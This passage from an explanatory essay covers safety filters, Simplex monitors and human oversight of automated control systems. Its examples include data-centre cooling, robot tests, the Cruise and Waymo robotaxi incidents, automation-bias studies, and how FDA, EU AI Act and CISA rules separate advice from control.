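The filter also needs a bound on the model's error. If the actual load is 1.4 and the filter uses 1.2, the room settles at 4.4. If engineers know that the load is at most 0.2 above the estimate, they can set the filter to use the worst case, which raises the minimum u at x = 3 from 0.8 to 1.2.

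Finally, the valve needs enough cooling capacity. With a load of 2.0, even u = 3 would let the room warm to 5 degrees. The problem would not show at first, because at x = 3 the filter would require only u = 2.4. Fifteen minutes later, it would require more cooling than the valve could supply. A better filter would check from the start whether a safe action will still exist several steps ahead.

Filters can prevent many collisions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) applied a filter to a learned controller for vehicles at a junction. Without the filter, there were collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 of 100 with four and 15 of 100 with five. With the filter there were none, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

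Robot arms near moving hazards are harder to protect. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter on a vision-language-action model reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66 to 27 per cent and raised the share in which the robot completed its task safely from 29 to 50 per cent. The improvement is large, but a robot that still collides in 27 per cent of episodes is not safe to work beside.

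A filter can also make a learned policy perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that the filter's corrections can push the robot into states that the training demonstrations barely covered. Braking along the planned path avoids this but can't take the robot around an obstacle. The paper's alternative is to train the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task by different paths.

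### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller that is verified, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because testing beforehand cannot guarantee that they will meet only situations their designers anticipated.

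The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the plant leaves the states from which that controller can recover. This requires a description of those states, but not of how the advanced controller works. In the cooling example, suppose the simple controller always sets u = 3, which can hold the room below 4 degrees for any load up to 1.9. At x = 3 the monitor can allow u = 0.2, because the next reading will be 3.8. At 3.8 the same setting would take the room to 4.5, so the monitor has to switch to u = 3 at that point, rather than wait for a reading above 4. The room then cools to 3.1.

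The monitor also needs a rule for when to switch back to the advanced controller. If it switches back as soon as u = 0.2 is safe for one more step, the valve swings between 0.2 and 3 almost every five minutes, which wears it out. If it waits until the room is below 1 degree, it switches only twice in about 40 minutes, but the advanced controller runs for less of the time. Boeing's redesign of MCAS goes further and keeps the software off for the rest of the flight once the two sensors disagree.

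Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. A small neural network was the advanced controller and a proportional rule was the backup. The monitor used the pendulum's angles and speeds to calculate an index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup was certain to recover. It switched to the backup when the index passed 1 and switched back to the network when the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and rebalanced it.

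The network ran on a separate virtual machine with no direct access to the motor, so a crash or cyber-attack there could not disable the backup. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's outputs were arriving on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

A monitor's most dangerous mistake is to treat a state as recoverable when it isn't. Nesti and colleagues looked for such mistakes by varying the numbers in their model by 5 per cent and found none, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. Their monitor used the present state instead of a prediction. They accepted this because their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the true region, and using the present state never caused a problem in their experiments.

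### Tests on other real robots

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) extended Simplex to several backup controllers, so that the monitor can choose the one best suited to the situation. On a physical robot following a path, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a controller trained by imitation. They describe a trade-off between filters, which can cause *chattering* (rapid changes in the action), and Simplex, which restricts the advanced controller to states from which engineers have certified that a backup can recover.

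*Layered Safety* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot by rolling up to three balls at it. A filter that planned ahead failed because it ran too slowly. A faster filter failed because it considered only the immediate future and its model ignored the limits on the robot's movements. Using both in sequence gave the highest success rate in every scenario, including one in which a yoga ball rolled towards a humanoid robot at 1.1 metres per second.

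*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a wheeled robot on ten random arrangements of obstacles. The best planner without a filter succeeded in seven, and planners that relied on geometry succeeded in at most four. The paper also tested learned filters, trained only on synthetic data, that checked a planner's output 200 times a second. The safety value that a filter calculated sometimes fell slightly below zero, which should have meant that the robot had left the safe region. The learned boundary was slightly wrong, and the robot avoided collisions in these cases only because the designers had added a margin around each obstacle.

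Sometimes no safe action is left. *FAITH* (2026) trained a filter to minimise harm in such cases. A humanoid robot using it regained its balance after a light push without touching a group of boxes, and fell away from them when it could not stay upright. These were demonstrations without safety statistics, and the method has no formal guarantee.

These trials are all small, and none shows how often a check would fail over years of use. They are better evidence of why particular designs fail than of how safe the successful ones are.

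### Google's eight safeguards

Google combined several kinds of check when it let software control the cooling of its data centres directly. Every five minutes, the cloud-based software received readings from thousands of sensors, chose new settings and sent them to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). They explain only some of them in detail, so the failures in the table are partly inferred from short descriptions.

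| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The software chooses an action whose results it can't predict well | The model is confident and wrong |
| Two-layer verification | The software chooses a setting that breaks a limit | Both sets of limits omit the hazard |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | The connection fails and the site keeps following old commands | The connection works but carries wrong data |
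| Continuous monitoring | Approved settings still lead to a broken limit | The sensors are wrong |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | The software stays in charge after breaking a limit | The neutral state is unsuitable |
| Smooth transfer | A sudden change of settings disturbs the plant | The situation needs a sudden change |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | Nothing controls the cooling after the software is off | The rules don't suit the conditions |
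| Human override | A problem that no automatic check recognises | Nobody notices in time |

In the two-layer verification, the cloud software first checks its choice against limits the operators have set. The local control system then checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out. It therefore carries out a faulty command from the cloud software only if the command falls within the local limits.

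The backup rules and the switch away from the learned controller closely resemble Simplex, although Gamble and Gao don't use that name. Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the safeguards took effect, so readers can't tell which mattered most.

### Shared faults and the wrong hazard

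Multiple checks provide less protection if a single fault can defeat several of them. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the network, the backup and the monitor all relied on the same two angle sensors. The virtual machines isolated the software, but a constant error in one sensor could have given all three a wrong angle.

Identical software has the same weakness. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that simultaneous failures come mainly from faults shared by every copy. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor over simple duplication. The lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* describe how the Boeing 777 combines duplication with different designs. It has three control channels, each with three different makes of processor, as well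 as a sophisticated new controller and an older one derived from the 747.

A check can also work as designed but protect against the wrong hazard. With a load of 1.9, the filter in the cooling example eventually requires u to be almost 3 to keep the room below 4 degrees. On a humid day, when that setting causes a leak, the filter would still override a controller that proposed less cooling. Adding a limit on humidity would fix this case, but someone would first have to recognise the problem.

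### The Cruise robotaxi

A fallback can itself be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the collision for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the technical review (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's software was designed to respond to a collision according to where the impact occurred, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost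 lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not classify that position as a suitable stopping place.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, eventually reaching 7.7 mph |
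| 3.8 | A wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Cruise designed the manoeuvre to reach a *minimal risk condition* away from moving traffic. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term means only a stable, stopped condition, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. A stopped vehicle is in real danger of being hit by another car, but here pulling over was far more dangerous than staying put.

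The car asked remote staff for help, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), but it started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed the staff's approval to move, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

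A cruder check prevented worse harm by stopping the car when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software did not recognise that a person was trapped, even though her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. But the wheel sensors could still detect a problem because they did not depend on the object tracking that had failed.

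Exponent and Koopman differ more over the first impact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises another of Exponent's findings, that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

### What a check catches and what a person catches

Automatic checks are better than a human operator at applying a known rule quickly and consistently. In the cooling example, if an operator took ten minutes to respond to the proposed u = 0.2, the room would already have passed 4 degrees. The filter corrects the setting before it reaches the valve.

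A person is better than an automatic check at noticing when a rule doesn't fit the situation. The remote staff at Cruise could see the pedestrian on the car's bonnet in a delayed video and hear the bumps, and they didn't need a rule written in advance to understand what this meant.

| Problem | Automatic check | Person approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| An action breaks a written limit | Catches it, if the measurements and model are good enough | May miss it when tired or busy |
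| A dangerous action takes effect within milliseconds | Can stop it | Too slow |
| A hazard is missing from the rules | Misses it, unless another limit happens to respond | May recognise it |
| A sensor is wrong | Catches it only if something independent disagrees | May notice from other cues, but can be misled by the same display |
| No permitted action is safe | Uses a fallback chosen in advance | Can improvise, if there is time |

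Designers can sometimes get both kinds of protection by having the automatic check stop the machine and a person decide whether it may move again. This would probably have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, since the remote staff connected within five seconds. But stopped robotaxis block roads, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with San Francisco by getting in the way of emergency crews. The machine must also be able to wait safely, which a car stopped on a quiet street usually can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

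## What people still do, and how the law separates advice from control

People still do several jobs after a loop closes, such as deciding whether a stopped machine may move again. The table gives examples for the server room and a fleet of robotaxis.

| Work | Server room | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Choosing the target temperature and how much energy savings matter | Deciding where the cars may drive and when to suspend service |
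| Watching | Comparing the thermometer with the power meter | Noticing a sudden rise in requests for help |
| Handling exceptions | Switching off equipment when no valve setting is safe | Calling an ambulance after a collision |
| Maintaining | Replacing a clogged valve | Repairing cars and retrieving stranded ones |
| Answering for results | Explaining a leak to the owner | Reporting to regulators |

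In Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo robotaxi's driving software braked, but the car still hit a student before stopping in its lane almost at once. A human agent working remotely in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Answering for results is the only one of these jobs that software can't do any part of, since a court can't fine a controller. Blame may instead fall on whoever was nearest the accident, even if that person had little chance to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

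### Agreeing limits in advance

When a system takes too many actions for people to approve each one, they can decide beforehand which ones it may take alone. A usable agreement specifies those actions, who must approve any others, how long the system should wait for an answer, and what it does if nobody responds.

Suppose the cooling controller may set u as high as 2.5 but needs the operator's approval to go higher, because high settings can cause condensation. With a load of 1.7 and the valve held at 2.5, the room would settle at 4.5 degrees above target, past the limit of 4. Starting from 2 degrees above target, it would take almost 80 minutes to reach that limit. The operator can therefore have up to an hour to reply, after which the controller should open the valve fully despite the risk of a leak. Without this default, a missed message could overheat the equipment.

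Companies that run driverless vehicles set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only offer information or advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility told the senator that its staff can also approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but had never used it outside training.

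Industrial suppliers expect a similar change in operators' work. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2026), a report sponsored by the software company AVEVA, describes workers spending less time approving routine actions and more time defining acceptable limits. AVEVA sells industrial AI, but its chief product officer still expects AI in plants to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, repetitive tasks.

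### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand, rather than eliminate, problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks without properly designed support.

One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant at that point, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running, but has had less practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may have lost this skill.

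In the cooling example calculated earlier, any gain above 2.0 makes the temperature swings grow if corrections take effect five minutes late. An operator who has forgotten how strongly the room responds might use a gain of 2.5, and the swings would then grow almost fourfold in an hour.

Operators also get little practice at taking over. If the controller hands over twice a year and five operators share the shifts, each takes over once every two and a half years on average. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, training on a simulator. But a simulator can't prepare operators for a fault its designers didn't think of.

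Doctors may lose skill faster than this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else might explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the AI only marked suspicious areas on a screen and the doctors did the rest of the work.

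Owners install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research, which found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

These losses may be avoidable. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens calls the trade-off behind the lumberjack effect "far from inevitable". He cites a 2010 study in which more automation improved routine work without necessarily making people worse at handling failures. Clear displays seemed to help, as did training people to expect the unexpected and understand the automation's logic. He presents these as hints. A display also can't replace practice at hands-on tasks such as turning a valve.

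### Approving wrong recommendations

An operator who approves each recommendation stays involved in every decision, which should avoid some of these problems, but only if the operator rejects bad recommendations. They may fail to do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in AI recommendations mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. Their randomised trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The trial was small and appeared as a preprint,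 but it suggests that training in AI doesn't by itself protect people from its mistakes.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in an experiment on mammograms. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
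|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. No patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and people would have far less reason to doubt a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

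An operator who approves everything turns a decision-support tool into a closed loop with an added delay. The delay lowers the usable gain, as calculated earlier, without adding any protection. The approval records won't show this, because a 99.9 per cent acceptance rate can mean either that the software is very good or that the operator has stopped checking.

Owners can test whether operators catch bad recommendations by inserting known errors, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The software shows a bad recommendation, records the operator's response, and blocks the action even if the operator approves it. If an operator rejects none of 20 such recommendations, the true detection rate is very likely below 14 per cent, and the owner should treat the system as a closed loop and add the automatic checks that a closed loop needs.

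### Taking over after inattention

Most experiments on takeover involve drivers. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control from an automated car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 82 metres in the overall average time and almost 600 metres in the longest condition average. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers supports Bainbridge's point about practice.

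Drivers who take over quickly don't always do it well. In a simulator study with 32 drivers, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some people five seconds' warning of an obstacle and others seven. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions, for example by checking their mirrors less.

Drivers can also fail to prevent a crash when they are looking at the hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many expected the car to deal with the object.

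Checking a supervisor's attention with a camera has a serious weakness, because the camera can't detect when someone who is looking at the road is waiting for the car to act. In a server room, an operator usually has minutes to respond, so slow reactions matter less than the false expectation that the system will act.

### When the machine acts and people advise it

In robotaxi companies, software makes the decisions and people advise it, which reverses the roles in decision support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents don't watch the cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to whichever qualified agent is free, and the driving software can use or reject the answer.

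The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car clean to how to get around an obstacle. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The letter gives an example in which a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The software can't always detect bad advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past.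 Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, because the software has less basis for overruling advice when its own assessment is uncertain. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist itself, but it requested advice about the bus because it could not resolve the question with enough certainty.

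The same report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines. The usual delay from the US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the car had been standing in front of the bus long enough for several vehicles to pass. A human mistake would be enough to explain what happened.

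### How many people a fleet needs

Remote assistance saves labour because cars rarely need help at the same moment. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each needs one minute of help every two hours. That makes 1,000 requests in 120 minutes, enough to keep about 8 people busy. If the requests come at random and 12 people are on duty, about one request in six has to wait, and the average wait across all requests is only 3 seconds.

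If something affects every car at once, so that each would need help every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 people to answer requests. The 12 on duty can answer 12 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 83 minutes but can drive for only nine minutes before it needs another. If the cars stand still until someone answers, more than half the fleet is stationary within ten minutes, and the number of stationary cars eventually levels off at nearly 900.

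Hiring 88 more people for a rare event would be expensive, and they would have almost nothing to do on other days. The company can instead let the cars proceed without an answer, make them park somewhere safe, or have one person make a decision for the whole fleet. It has to prepare each of these options before the event. A company also needs to know how often its cars ask for help under unusual conditions. Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies declined to give Markey's office their request rates.

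### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

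Waymo gave no count of the stopped cars at first. At a state hearing on 9 January 2026, its representative said the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of cases the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

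The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
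| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The accounts agree on the main events but differ on the effects. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Firefighters had a problem with the car at the substation well before the requests surged, but it may have stopped for a reason other than the dark signals, so it doesn't disprove Waymo's claim.

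Waymo also warns that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. This is fair, and the city accepts that its own records can't separate the cars' effects from the power cut's. But the city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount, because staff were busy with the emergency. Suspending the service evidently didn't clear the streets, because cars that couldn't cross junctions couldn't return to their depots.

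Emergency dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars to move first, but they, like the cars, had to wait for the company to respond. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that such a blockage is hard to clear if remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

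Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, although designing the cars to wait until someone answered made the staff shortage much worse. Waymo calls its agents' input advice, but if a car won't move without it, the agent has the same veto as an operator who must approve each action, even if nobody intended that.

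Waymo's changes are consistent with this explanation. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, which should shorten the delay between a surge and a suspension, previously 55 minutes. They can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision then replaces thousands of smaller ones, and a mistake in it would affect every car in the region. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that supervisors at a city hearing in March doubted that the promised changes were enough. KQED later reported another traffic breakdown, on 4 July, which a supervisor asked Waymo to explain.

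### The FDA: can the clinician check the reasons?

Officials have drawn the line between advice and control in several ways. A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
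- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The last condition is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by advice. In its guidance on the law, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the software to explain its inputs, logic and limitations in terms the professional can follow. It also excludes software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor may not have time for the review. Before the revision, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

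The law classes some software that only gives advice as a device, along with pumps that set the insulin dose themselves. An app that advises patients on their insulin dose fails the test because patients aren't health professionals. A program that finds tumours in scans also fails, even though it leaves every decision to a doctor.

A deeper weakness is that the test requires only that a professional be able to review the reasons. The doctors in the Pakistani trial could have worked out each written case for themselves, but the errors still lowered their scores.

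In 2023, the FDA published separate guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control* devices, which measure something in the patient's body, such as blood pressure, and automatically adjust a treatment that a clinician would normally adjust. The guidance covers topics from earlier sections, including sensors, delays, the controller's stability and a fallback mode. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider complacency and loss of skill among clinicians, who must take over when the automatic mode stops. Decision support is judged on what a clinician can understand, but the manufacturer of a closed-loop device has to show that the whole loop works.

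### The EU: can a person oversee it and stop it?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Under the same article, overseers should stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

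These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components of electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

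The Act's definition of AI covers systems that make recommendations as well as those that make decisions, so connecting a model to a valve doesn't by itself change its legal category. The system's purpose matters more, because the Act focuses on components that protect people or infrastructure. Software that protects a power station from overheating could be high-risk even if it only advises, while a controller that only saves energy in a data centre probably isn't.

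Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum time for a person to react. A stop button would satisfy a common-sense reading of the rule for a laundry-folding robot, but it would do little for an unstable plasma, where people can only set limits beforehand. The article's reference to automation bias is welcome but weak, because the drivers in the test-track study knew they were supposed to supervise the car.

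### CISA: what can reach the machinery?

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes in places such as water plants and refineries. The document is voluntary advice for the owners of such plants.

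It focuses more than the other two on how AI connects to the machinery. It favours designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI permanent access back in, so that an attacker who takes over the analysis can't move a valve. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants, that people should remain responsible for safety, and that operators should keep the skills to run the plant manually.

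This line is close to the distinction between a digital shadow and a digital twin. It is the easiest of the three to inspect because an engineer can trace the cables and check the permissions. But that inspection won't reveal an operator who copies every recommendation into the control system by hand, in which case the software effectively controls the plant even though the network looks safe.

| Official line | The software | The link to the actuator | The time a person has |
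|---|---|---|---|
| FDA test for decision support | Yes: its inputs, users and explanations | Indirectly, since the output must be a recommendation | Yes, by excluding time-critical decisions |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop control | Yes: the controller | Yes: the whole loop | Partly, when a clinician has to take over |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes: its purpose and whether people can understand it | Partly, through the power to stop it | Only by implication |
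| CISA and partners | Yes, with a warning about language models | Yes: access to the control network | Only by implication |

Robotaxis fall largely outside these rules. The AI Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate legislation, and Markey's office found no US federal standard for remote assistance. After the power cut, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for regulation of how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

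California's utilities commission counts every stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help. The figure of 1,593 comes from this count. The published count doesn't distinguish a two-minute wait from one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. SFMTA has asked for the duration and location of each stop, which Waymo reports to the commission but treats as confidential.

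## What happened when tasks moved from advice to direct control

A company could measure what direct control adds by running the same software at one plant, letting it advise the operators on some days and act by itself on others. None of the cases below includes that test. The evidence consists of companies' before-and-after figures, trials of new controllers against older automatic ones, and medical trials in which people handed over part of their work. The medical trials are the most informative, but the best-known case is the cooling of Google's data centres.

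### Google's data centres

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described software that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Its neural networks learned from sensor records to predict a site's *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep both within limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

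The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day" at one live site. PUE dropped when the recommendations were on and rose again when they were off. Comparing on and off periods in the same building on the same day is sensible, but the post omits how many days the test lasted and how much the results varied. The saving is also "up to 40 percent" in one place in the post and a consistent 40 percent in another.

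Evans and Gao also express the same result as a smaller figure, a 15 per cent reduction in PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, for example, that would lower PUE to about 1.10 and reduce the building's total electricity use by 1.6 per cent.

The operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer. But they told the developers that following it took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Google responded with new software that controlled the cooling directly, applying its own settings subject to the eight safeguards described earlier. Gamble and Gao announced the change in August 2018.

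Gamble and Gao reported that the saving rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent over nine months. They measured it in kilowatts per ton, the power needed for each unit of cooling, against a baseline from before AI control. They attributed the rise to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million in that time.

That explanation is plausible, but the graph can't confirm it. Each point is a figure for the previous twelve months, but the system had been in place for only "a matter of months", so the early points presumably cover fewer seasons of direct control than the later ones. Cooling also takes less power in cold weather, and one operator was impressed that the software had learned to exploit winter conditions. It is unclear from the post whether the figures are adjusted for the weather.

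### Why the 40 per cent is not comparable

It would be easy to conclude from these figures that advice saved more than control, but they measure different things.

| | Advice (2016) | Direct control (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | 40% | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Baseline | The same site with the recommendations off | Historical performance before AI control |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Power per ton of cooling |
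| Period | A live test, with one day shown | Trailing twelve months |
| Operating limits | Predicted temperature and pressure had to stay within constraints | Deliberately narrower than the software could have used |

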